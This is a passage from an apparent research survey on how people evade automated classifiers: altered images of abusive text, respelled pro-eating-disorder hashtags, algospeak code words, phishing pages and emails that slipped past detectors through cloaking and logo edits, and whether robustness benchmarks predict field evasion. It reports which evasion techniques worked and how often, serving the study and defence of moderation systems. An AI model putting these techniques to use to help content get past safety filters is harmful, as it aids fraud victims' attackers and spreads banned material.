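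The researchers found 21 kinds of alteration. Scribbling over the text was the most common, at 46.3%, followed by writing it from right to left (14.9%), blurring (14.6%), rotation (7.9%) and mirroring (7.5%). Seven kinds appeared in only one image each (0.4%).

The researchers applied these alterations to pictures of new abusive text and tested them in March 2023 on services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Scribbling, the most popular alteration, was among the less effective, getting between 6% and 34% of the pictures through, depending on the service. Blurring got at least 90% past every service, and mirroring at least 86%.

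People probably still prefer scribbling partly because readers can look past a few stray lines but have to flip a mirrored picture back to read it. The test may also have understated how well scribbling works, because the researchers laid a ready-made scribble over each picture. A person can scribble over the words that matter and add more lines if the first attempt fails.

An overall error rate depends heavily on how often people use each alteration. The paper's summary reports error rates of up to 100%. The simple average of Google's 21 results for abusive text is 56%, but weighting each result by how often users made that alteration lowers the average to 35%.

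### Banned hashtags on Instagram

Both of these studies are snapshots, so they can't show how writing changes when a platform starts to enforce a rule. Researchers could study that change after Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders in April 2012. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined how users responded, and *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same data further.

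The data came from 6.5 million public posts made between January 2011 and November 2014. The researchers identified 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or placed behind a warning, then searched for respellings and checked them by hand. They found 672, or about 40 for each original. About 2.4 million posts contained an original or respelled hashtag, and 51% of those contained only respellings.

Stewart and colleagues used edit distance to measure how much each respelling differed from the original word. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. Changing "holiday" to "hollidey" takes one insertion and one substitution, so the distance is two.

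A ban on exact words is easy to get around because a word can be respelled in so many ways. A typical eight-letter word has 434 variants at an edit distance of one, even if people use only the 26 plain letters: 200 substitutions, 226 insertions and 8 deletions. A ban on the exact word misses all of these variants, which a filter that tolerates one edit would catch. On the Instagram data, such a filter would have matched 253 of the 672 respellings, and one that tolerated two edits would have matched 474. As with perceptual hashes, a looser match also catches innocent items, because unrelated words such as "house" and "horse" can be only one edit apart.

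After the ban, the share of Instagram posts with a respelled hashtag rose by an average of 13 percentage points, and the respellings became less like the original hashtags over time. Twitter had no such ban, and a sample of 4,043 tweets showed no significant change. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained a respelling, compared with 15.0% of the tweets.

The ban can't account for the whole 37-point gap. If respelling rose by only 13 points after the ban, it must already have been common on Instagram, at least in the posts the researchers could collect. Instagram also blocked searches for many of the banned tags, so posts that used only the original spellings were probably harder to find, which would make respelling look more common than it was. The rise after the ban is better evidence of the ban's effect, because the search block affected posts from both before and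 after it.

Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with respelled tags received more likes and comments. Stewart and colleagues then controlled for each post's author, topic and number of hashtags, and found that having a respelled tag made no clear difference to either. Posts with more hashtags got more likes and comments, probably because they were easier to find. Respellings further from the original were associated with slightly more likes, but not more comments.

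Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with respelled tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. In its headline, the university also said that banning words "makes it worse". The data support only the narrower conclusion that the ban failed to stop people from using these tags and pushed them towards new spellings. People who respelled the tags may already have been the most unwell or the most committed, so the ban may not have caused the darker content. The researchers suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to help.

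### Code words and their audience

Algospeak is the common name for the respellings, euphemisms and code words that people use to avoid automated moderation. The linguist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed in the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), describes users altering spelling, sound and meaning. A respelling tends to stop working soon if the platform is paying attention. Daniel Klug, who studies TikTok, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that the platform soon learns a new spelling, "so people move to new codes, images or even gestures".

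A code word hides a message from classifiers better than a misspelling does, but fewer readers understand the message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and used seven methods to alter between one and five of the most important words in each, producing 700 altered sentences. They then asked seven language models to decide whether each sentence was misinformation and, separately, to work out the original words.

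The detailed results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It still flagged more than 80% of sentences after five words were misspelled. But replacing an average of only 2.7 words with code words got half of the sentences through, and replacing four got 80% through. The model could usually recover misspelled words, but it recovered the original from a single code word only 40% of the time.

A model that reads misspellings this well does much of the normalization itself, so changed characters probably matter less against newer classifiers than they did against the services that Wang and colleagues tested. Code words remain a problem for classifiers, but they can also confuse the writer's audience. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos. He told BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet*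 (2025) that much of the audience won't know whom he means.

The experiment by Fillies and colleagues probably exaggerates how much altered wording hinders understanding in groups that already share a code. They made up their substitutions for the test, so no community had learned them, and they tested decoding with models rather than people. They expect people with more shared background to understand more heavily altered text. A close-knit group could therefore use code words that evade a classifier without confusing its own members, while someone who wants to reach the general public has to stay closer to ordinary language.

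Eating-disorder communities have moved in this direction since the Instagram ban. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos in which pictures of animals stand for frailty and an everyday word invites insiders to post their weight in the comments. The word is correctly spelled and the animals are harmless, so neither a word filter nor an image classifier has anything to flag. A classifier that analyzes the picture, caption and replies together might still catch such a video. Coded requests to a language model pose the same difficulty.

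### Habit, humour and mistaken beliefs

Much of the altered text on social media isn't an attempt to get banned content past a classifier, and some of it contains nothing banned. Grant-Allen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok*, studied 188 videos from ten of the most-viewed hashtags on those subjects in June 2023. Several of the tags were abbreviated or respelled, and each of these had between about 108 million and 7.4 billion views. Some videos glamorized self-harm, but others gave advice on recovery or commemorated people who had died. One tag with 304 million views was missing a letter from "awareness", which could easily have been a typing mistake that other people copied.

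A platform that treated respelling as a sign of bad intent would remove some posts that help people. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) found TikTok creators using algospeak to get around restrictions they considered unjust. These creators may well be trying to get past a classifier, but they expect it to flag acceptable posts by mistake.

People can also respell words to show that they belong to a group. Stewart and colleagues found that people in their first ten weeks in Instagram's eating-disorder community used the most extreme spellings and later drifted back towards the standard ones. These newcomers may have been trying to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. They may instead have been returning members whom Instagram had banned, being more careful with a new account. Only this last explanation involves evasion, and the researchers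 couldn't test it because they had no record of when each account was created.

Mistaken beliefs about moderation probably explain much of this evasion as well. YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny that they keep lists of forbidden words. In August 2025, thousands of people posted about protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles as if they were attending a "music festival", believing that platforms would otherwise bury the posts. The linguist Adam Aleksic told his followers that there was no evidence of such suppression, according to BBC News. People wanted to join in the joke, so the coded posts did better than plain ones, which persuaded users that platforms were censoring the topic.

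Users have some reason to suspect that platforms suppress posts. Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, and leaked documents in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled. But a coded post's popularity doesn't show that the code got it past a classifier. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a creator who posted about the "festival", said "I have no clue" when asked whether the code words had made a difference.

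People also alter many words with no obvious need for disguise. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film summaries from 96 YouTube channels, most of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word. The study counted only cases where Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, so the true amount of alteration was higher.

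Even so, creators usually left sensitive words unaltered. Words about killing were altered most often, but only 5.5% of the time. Creators also disguised harmless words such as "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese law forbids advertisers from making absolute claims. Film summaries are not adverts, and a Douyin vice-president has said that the platform applies those limits only to online sales. He also said that some of the supposed word bans were rumours.

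Zhao then restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check their text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 (35.7%) of the 171 words that creators had altered. They also flagged thousands of terms, most of which creators had left unaltered. These tools are not the platforms' own classifiers, so the other 110 alterations may still have been necessary. Zhao concludes that creators respond to what they believe about moderation rather than to what platforms moderate.

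Even when a disguised post breaks a platform's rules, its survival doesn't show that the disguise worked. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked far-right videos that spread through shared sounds on TikTok and found that few disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the audio or text. If the platform leaves most undisguised hatred up, a disguised post would probably have stayed up without the disguise. To measure a disguise's effect in the field, researchers would need to compare similar posts with and without it, including posts that the platform removed, and usually only the platform has records of those.

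## Phishing and email that got past working detectors

A phishing page imitates a bank, shop or email provider to get visitors to type in their passwords. The page has to get past a detector and then deceive a person, whereas viewers of a pirated boxing match already want the content. Phishers therefore have more reason to hide their edits than most evaders on social media. The money they stand to make can also pay for the extra effort. If attackers use optimized attacks anywhere, phishing is a likely place.

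Missed fraud is also better documented than missed moderation violations. A social network that fails to flag an edited picture may never find out, but security companies have analysts check doubtful pages, and many employers ask staff to report suspicious emails. Researchers have used both the analysts' findings and the staff reports to study what got past detectors.

### Pages that left a detector uncertain

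Web browsers check addresses against blocklists of known phishing sites. These blocklists rarely flag legitimate sites but can't recognize new phishing sites, so some security companies also use detectors that judge a page by its appearance. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe one at a company they call Sigma. The detector compares each page with stored pages from well-known brands. If a page closely resembles PayPal's login page but doesn't belong to PayPal, the detector flags it. If the page resembles no known brand, the detector lets it through. To avoid false alarms, Sigma also lets users reach pages that score in between, but it queues those pages for analysts to check.

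*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, examines pages from this middle range, along with Facebook's layered spam defence and an evasion contest. A well-known cybersecurity company supplied data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that studied adverts on Tieba) calls the 9,000 pages false negatives, although the detector had marked them as uncertain and sent them for review. The label is fair if users could open the pages before anyone reviewed them, as at Sigma. Phishing pages that the detector confidently scored as harmless were not sent for review, so they are not among the 9,000. An optimized attack that pushed a page's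 score as low as possible would probably have put the page in that missing group. Calculating an evasion rate would also require the number of phishing pages that the detector caught in the same month.

The vast majority of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A page can be unfamiliar without being disguised, for example because it imitates a brand missing from that data, so the total is weak evidence of how many phishers were trying to evade the detector.

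### The 100 pages examined closely

Apruzzese and colleagues then took 100 of the remaining pages, and two researchers tried to infer from each page's appearance how the phisher had evaded the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues reproduce the counts.

| Technique | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
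| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combine techniques. Anyone could make these changes with ordinary tools, and several, such as blurring and added patterns, also appeared on the Tieba adverts. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques have been known for decades.

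The table records what two people thought phishers had done. A logo may be blurry because the phisher carelessly copied a small image. As Yuan, Hao and colleagues note, only the person who made a page could confirm the strategy behind it. They also had no access to the company's detector, so they couldn't check whether the blurry logo had confused it. And researchers who judge pages by eye would miss optimized changes too small to see.

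### The search for a known case

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and failures involving AI. They found no incident that anyone had traced to adversarial examples or to an attacker computing gradients.

This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. An incident enters the database only if someone notices it, works out the cause and makes it public. A phisher with a working optimized attack has good reason to keep it secret, and the victims would see only a convincing page. The search is also several years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support the claim that no case is known, and does not report a new search.

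The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove the claim in their title. In their conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing pages support the narrower claim that pages with simple visible changes are common among those that a commercial detector can't confidently classify.

### Seven detectors on real phishing pages

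Sigma's analysts see only the pages that were difficult for one detector. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven published detectors on phishing pages in general. They collected pages reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023, grouped those that looked similar, and took at most 1,000 from each group. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. The limit stopped a few huge campaigns from dominating the results, but as a result the detection rates don't reflect the mix of pages that users encounter. The researchers also left out small groups, so rare or narrowly targeted designs are missing.

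All seven detectors did worse than their developers had reported from smaller, curated datasets. Ji and colleagues put the overall fall at 20.7%. The table shows how six of the detectors did on the 110 brands they had on file and on the other 160. The figures for those 160 are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Detector | What it compares | Caught, brands on file | Caught, other brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
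|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 31.2% | 16.2% |
| PhishZoo | Logos with whole page | 86.4% | 86.1% | 93.9% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 26.1% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | Logos and login forms | 66.2% | 22.3% | 0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole page | 40.6% | 43.0% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole page | 31.3% | 27.9% | 26.4% |

The seventh detector, DynaPhish, looks up brands through Google, which made it too expensive to run on every page. It caught 22% of a sample of 4,190 pages, one from each group.

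PhishZoo appears to do well on every brand only because it flags almost every page, including 94% of legitimate ones. Evasion rates therefore mean little without false positive rates. PhishIntention's false positive rate of zero is less certain than it looks, because the 2,500 legitimate pages were monthly snapshots of only 100 websites.

The three detectors that compare a page's logo with stored logos did far worse on brands they didn't have on file. A phisher can therefore get past them by imitating a less common brand, without altering anything. Many misses on brands they did have on file happened because the stored logos were out of date. When the researchers added newer logos, Phishpedia's miss rate on those brands fell from 25.5% to 12.0%, a drop of more than half. Some phishers may have chosen a logo because the detector lacked it, but many had probably just copied the brand's current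 page.

### Three ways past the detectors

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of the six detectors in the table, to find out why the detectors failed. They describe three ways the pages evaded detection. Some exploit a weakness in the detector's pipeline, the steps it performs before and after comparing images. Others have a logo that looks genuine to a person but scores just below the threshold. The rest make a simple visible change, such as removing the logo or changing its colour.

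For the four detectors that use logos, the researchers counted how many of the missed pages had visible changes and how many had logos that looked like the original.

| Detector | Visible change | Logo looks like the original |
|---|---|---|
| Involution | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 64.9% |

Some of the visible changes may not have been attempts at evasion. The most common change for both Phishpedia and PhishIntention was an outdated logo, found in 19.4% and 15.4% of their misses respectively, and a phisher who reuses an old copy of a page will also have the old logo. Removing the logo accounted for 3.7% to 8.8% of misses, depending on the detector.

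Ji and colleagues did not count the pipeline route separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate. PhishIntention missed 377 pages on which it had correctly located a genuine-looking logo. Only 28 remained after the researchers excluded pages that had failed the detector's other checks, such as the one for a login form. The other 349, about 35% of the 1,000 misses, apparently got through because of those checks. Phishpedia does not check for a login form, and the same subtraction gives only 39 pages, or about 4%.

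Ji and colleagues describe this route as directly attacking the model pipeline, but it isn't an optimized attack. If PhishIntention finds no login form, it treats the page as harmless whatever the logo looks like, so there is no score for the phisher to lower. To exploit this, a phisher needs at most to guess that the check exists, and may not need to do even that. PhishIntention found no login form on 2,155 of the 4,190 sampled pages, and some phishing sites probably put the form on a later page for reasons unrelated to detectors. Where a phisher did remove a form to avoid detection, the edit was a trivial transformation.

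The genuine-looking logos are more likely to have been optimized to evade the detector. Ji and colleagues note that most of them scored just below the detector's threshold, and that one fake Facebook logo differed from the original in areas that might matter to a detector but that people would barely notice. They suggest that phishers might be developing ways to stay under the threshold while keeping a logo convincing.

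The scores can be explained another way. Every page in the sample scored below the threshold because the researchers had selected pages that the detector missed. A good imitation of a logo will still score fairly high, so missed imitations will tend to score just below the threshold even if no attacker has calculated how to evade the detector. The "just below" range was also wide, from 0.6 to 0.83 for Phishpedia.

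A second measurement is evidence against invisible changes. The researchers compared 934 of these logos with the originals using structural similarity, which scores identical images at 1. About 93% scored below 0.7, while a change too small to see would normally leave the score close to 1. The test can't rule out optimization, because the researchers had to guess which original each phisher had copied, and a difference in size or position can also lower the score. But most of these logos probably differed from the originals in ordinary ways.

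Ji and colleagues also made their own test pages by altering the logos of 110 real brands, and put them at lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia flagged 68% of the unaltered pages, 59% of those with optimized changes and 53% of those with simple visible ones. Among the simple changes, it still flagged 66% of pages with a rotated logo, but only 18% after a colour change and 11% after the logo was removed. The researchers computed the optimized changes against one model and reused them on others. A phisher with a copy of the target detector could probably make more effective optimized changes, but one without a copy would have evaded Phishpedia more often by changing the colours.

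### Emails that got past every filter

Besides appearance, a company's email filter examines the sender, text, attachments and any linked pages. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied malicious emails that had passed all of these checks at five companies, most of them in the travel business.

The companies receive more than 60 million emails a month, and their filters block 17% as spam or malicious. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered emails each month as suspicious, and experts confirm that about 500 of those are malicious. The experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails between January and October 2024.

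About half of these emails (49.6%) contained no link or other web content. Most of those were attempts to start a conversation, such as a message from a supposed supplier about an unpaid bill. Like coded posts on social media, such an email can consist entirely of ordinary words, and to catch it a filter would need a way to check whether the bill exists. Another 15.9% led to error pages, and 4.5% led to pages that the researchers' software couldn't get past without a person's help.

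The remaining 1,551 emails (29.9%) led to a working phishing page. The table shows the techniques that Boulila and colleagues found. The first two percentages are out of the 1,267 emails they identified as seeking login details. The others are calculated out of the 1,551, although the count for filler text may include some emails from outside that group.

| Technique | Emails | Share |
|---|---|---|
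| Cloudflare's test for automated visitors | 943 | 74.4% |
| Google's test for automated visitors | 314 | 24.8% |
| Code that interferes with analysis of the page | 295 | 19.0% |
| Page checks that the visitor is an intended victim | 294 | 19.0% |
| Long filler text in the email | 270 | 17.4% |
| Lookup of the visitor's network address | 145 | 9.3% |
| Slight colour shift across the page | 103 | 6.6% |
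| One-time password needed to open the page | 47 | 3.0% |
| Browser inspection tools disabled | 39 | 2.5% |
| Malformed QR code | 35 | 2.3% |
| Checks on browser, language and time zone | 15 | 1.0% |
| Custom puzzle, such as a sum | 11 | 0.7% |
| Ready-made software for identifying browsers | 5 | 0.3% |

Most of these techniques are forms of cloaking, which means showing the phishing page to people while hiding it from automated scanners. The two most common ones use services that legitimate websites rely on to keep out bots. Cloaking stops the classifier from receiving the page, rather than altering the page to lower its score, so even a perfect image classifier would miss it.

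Phishers also registered their web addresses in advance, a median of 24 days before the email arrived, probably because many filters treat new addresses as suspicious. Most addresses appeared in only one reported email, which gives filters little data to learn from. Only 15.7% of the addresses used misspellings, brand names or similar tricks to look legitimate, so a scanner that looks mainly for these tricks would miss most of the addresses.

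As with the QR codes on the Tieba adverts, an ordinary phone could read the malformed codes but the defender's scanner could not. Boulila and colleagues tested three leading commercial email filters in April 2024, and two failed to find the malicious link. Both can now read such codes.

The slight colour shift is the closest thing in these records to the subtle alterations studied in academic research. It barely changes how a page looks and is probably meant to defeat software that compares pages by appearance. But all 167 pages with a colour shift used the same one, whereas an optimized attack would normally compute a different change for each page. Someone may have chosen the setting by trial and error against a detector. The shift had little effect on the researchers' own perceptual hashes, which mainly use greyscale.

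A technique's share of these emails does not show how well it works. If three-quarters of the blocked phishing emails also led to a Cloudflare test, the test would have made no difference, even though 74.4% of the emails that got through used it. Boulila and colleagues say they could rarely tell which technique had got an email past the filters, because they couldn't examine how the commercial products classified emails.

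The collection also contains only emails that an employee noticed and reported, so it leaves out any email that fooled everyone who received it. Almost three-quarters of the 1,551 imitated the companies' own login pages, which may mean that phishers target particular companies, or that employees are better at spotting a fake version of a page they use every day.

About 30% of the pages that imitated the companies' login screens loaded the logo or background from the companies' real servers. A company that monitors such requests could discover a fake page as soon as someone opens it.

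### Whether people notice

A phishing page that gets past a detector still fails if the visitor recognizes it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested whether people recognize such pages with 470 participants in the United States. All knew that the study was about phishing, and each judged 15 screenshots. Half saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with legitimate ones. The other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers had made some of these to defeat their own detector and took the others from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined.

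| Type of phishing page | Correctly recognized |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |
| Laboratory page with a new background | 50% |
| Laboratory page with extra images at the bottom | 53% |
| Laboratory page with the password visible | 56% |
| Laboratory page with added typing errors | 85% |

Participants found the real evasive pages easier to recognize as phishing than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that some of the edits phishers make to evade detectors also make the pages less convincing to people. The edits may not explain the whole difference, though, because the evasive pages imitated eight brands and the ordinary ones fifteen, and the two sets came from different years.

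Even so, a page that more people recognize can be worth making. Ordinary phishing pages fooled 49% of participants and the real evasive pages fooled 37%. Suppose that a detector catches a share $c$ of ordinary pages and none of the altered ones. The altered pages then fool more people overall if

$$0.37 > 0.49\,(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c > 24\%$$

The pages with typing errors fooled only 15% of participants, so a phisher would gain from using them only if the detector caught more than about 69% of ordinary pages. The researchers' own detector caught 98%, so almost any edit that gets a page past it would help the phisher, even one that makes most visitors suspicious.

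When participants explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the edits, apart from typing errors. For pages with typing errors, 74% of the reasons mentioned the errors, but for pages with a new background, only 4% mentioned the background. People who had never seen the original and the copy side by side had little reason to notice even a change as large as a new background.

People may do worse when nobody has warned them. Draganovic and colleagues showed 18 real pages from Sigma's uncertain range to 126 people, mostly in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, without mentioning phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand, and the average answer was about 4. Some may only have meant that they recognized the brand, so the answers probably overstate how many people would have typed in a password. The researchers also picked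 the pages by hand from hundreds that Sigma gave them, most of which were poorly made.

Both studies found that familiarity with a brand did not protect people. In the American study, participants were slightly less accurate on brands whose websites they visited often. In the European study, people who knew a brand were more likely to accept a fake version of its page. Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause.

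## How well robustness benchmarks predict field evasion

Most developers lack field data like the records from Sigma or the five companies, so they usually compare classifiers on a benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run. A benchmark is a good guide if the classifiers that score well on it are also the hardest to evade in practice. The main benchmarks use optimized attacks, but most evaders in the field data used simple edits, cloaking or ordinary words.

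### What the standard benchmarks measure

The most widely used robustness benchmark is RobustBench, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). It ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a perturbation budget. The images show everyday things such as deer rather than banned content. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the main budget at 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for larger ones, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At 8/255, no pixel may change by more than about 0.03. The blur in the four-pixel example changed every pixel by 0.1, more than three times that limit.

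RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Three use the classifier's gradients, and the fourth searches at random using only the classifier's output. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change enough to fool the classifier. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. One classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and repeating its random search 30 times cut it to 7.4%. The top classifier in 2021 correctly labelled 92.2% of unaltered small images and 66.6% of attacked ones.

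RobustBench excludes classifiers that round their inputs so coarsely that the gradient disappears, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimization problem for each image. Croce and colleagues made this rule because these features tend to block gradient-based attacks without making a classifier much harder to fool. Rounding is also a form of normalization, so a platform that normalizes images before classifying them may run a system that the benchmark would exclude. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini urged researchers to study real content filters, where an attacker can send only a limited number of queries and doesn't know the network or how the service processes images.

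Text has no agreed limit on how much an attack may change the input, comparable to 8/255 for images. Researchers instead run collections of published attacks, such as the software package TextAttack. AdvGLUE is a set of standard language tasks with sentences altered by such attacks. A typical attack finds the words that matter most to the classifier's score, tries several replacements for each, and keeps the one that lowers the score most.

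### What it would mean to predict evasion

A benchmark predicts field evasion if classifiers rank in much the same order by benchmark score as by evasion rate in the field. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The five classifiers in this table are invented.

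| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Rank | Field evasion rate | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 1 | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| B | 61% | 2 | 45% | 5 | 3 |
| C | 55% | 3 | 22% | 1 | 2 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 38% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2% | 5 | 25% | 2 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 4 + 9 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 26. With $n$ classifiers and a difference in rank of $d$ for each, the correlation is

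$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{5 \times 24} = -0.3$$

A developer who relied on this benchmark would choose A, even though evaders would get past C and E less often. Five classifiers are also too few for a firm conclusion. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of those give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a correlation that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

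A fair comparison would run every classifier on the same banned items, including those that platforms blocked, with each threshold set to the same false positive rate. Without matched rates, a classifier could rank first by flagging nearly everything, as PhishZoo did on phishing pages.

None of the field studies of images, text or phishing compared benchmark results with evasion in the field, and neither did the papers behind the main benchmarks. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have tested whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others, and whether algorithms change content in ways that resemble what people do.

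### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Developers usually harden a classifier by training it on optimized attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how far the benefit extends in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained photograph classifiers against attacks with increasingly large budgets, then tested them on six attacks absent from training, including artificial snow, fog, warping and compression. They scored each classifier against each attack, with 100 meaning that it did as well as the best classifier trained against that attack.

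| Training budget (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Score against the same kind of attack | Score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A little hardening helped against every attack. Beyond a budget of 4, more hardening still improved performance against the familiar attack, but it stopped improving performance against the others and then reduced it. The classifier that scored best against the benchmark's own kind of attack ranked third of the seven against unfamiliar ones.

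A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, tested older and newer networks against eight unfamiliar attacks. Hardening raised the older ResNet-50's accuracy under these attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%. The newer ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 19.2% without hardening, even though the standard attack fooled it on every image.

Accuracy varied widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. The hardened ConvNeXt network did much better than the larger, unhardened one against compression (39.0% correct, compared with 0%) and snow (30.2% and 4.0%). It did worse against warping (23.8% and 39.1%), pixelation (9.7% and 15.5%) and overlaid coloured shapes (2.5% and 16.1%). The two networks differ in size and training data, so hardening may not account for all of the differences in accuracy.

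These results also come from optimized attacks. In the snow attack, for example, an algorithm chose the brightness of each snowflake, and random snow reduced accuracy far less. The results show that robustness to one optimized attack carries over to some optimized attacks better than others, but they don't measure how well hardened classifiers handle the ordinary blur and noise that evaders use.

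Croce and colleagues found that classifiers with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on pictures with random noise, blur or bad weather. However, these classifiers often had higher ordinary accuracy too, which might explain the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) published data in *OODRobustBench* that help to separate the two effects. They tested 706 hardened classifiers on pictures from other collections and on pictures with fifteen artificial changes, including noise, blur, fog and compression. They also tried six unfamiliar attacks, some of which recoloured or warped the image.

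The next table uses their scores for the ten classifiers with the highest robust accuracy on small images. It gives the rank correlation between each of two possible predictors and each of three outcomes.

| Outcome | Predicted from robust accuracy | Predicted from ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on changed pictures, with no attack | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Robustness to the standard attack on changed pictures | 0.81 | 0.24 |
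| Robustness to six unfamiliar attacks | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The first row is closest to what evaders on Tieba did, and in that row ordinary accuracy ranked the ten classifiers almost perfectly. Robust accuracy was the better predictor only when the same attack appeared again on different pictures.

One classifier strongly affects these correlations because it ranked tenth on robust accuracy but second on ordinary accuracy. Without it, the correlations for robust accuracy rise from 0.45 to 0.87 in the first row and from 0.40 to 0.80 in the third. Ordinary accuracy still has the higher correlation in the first row, at 0.99, but no longer in the third. The ten classifiers also had similar robust accuracies (64.7% to 70.7%), so small differences could change their ranking.

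Li and colleagues found that a classifier's robustness to the standard attack on ordinary pictures was a good predictor of its robustness to that attack on changed pictures, but a poor predictor of its robustness to attacks that don't follow the usual kind of limit on how much a picture can be altered. When they averaged both sorts of test, one classifier dropped from 22nd to 57th in the ranking and another rose from 70th to 3rd. The one that dropped had lost 46 percentage points of robustness on pictures with one common type of random noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

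*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a similar split. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary test data are also more accurate under many natural changes to the data. The same is not true of robustness to adversarial changes of limited size, because normally trained classifiers have almost none, however accurate they are.

Hardening can make classifiers less accurate when the angle and background change. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports a test of 20 hardened classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects rotated, seen from unusual viewpoints, and in unexpected surroundings. Hardened classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images too, but these did worse on ObjectNet than that would explain, apparently because hardening made them rely more on cues such as the background. ObjectNet doesn't contain rotated copies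 of known pictures, so the result is only loosely comparable to what happens when an evader turns an advert on its side.

The strength of a change also matters. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one classifier's lead over another can vanish when the same change gets only slightly stronger. A benchmark fixes the strength in advance, but an evader can blur a picture as much as the audience will tolerate.

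### Tests on classifiers for unsafe images

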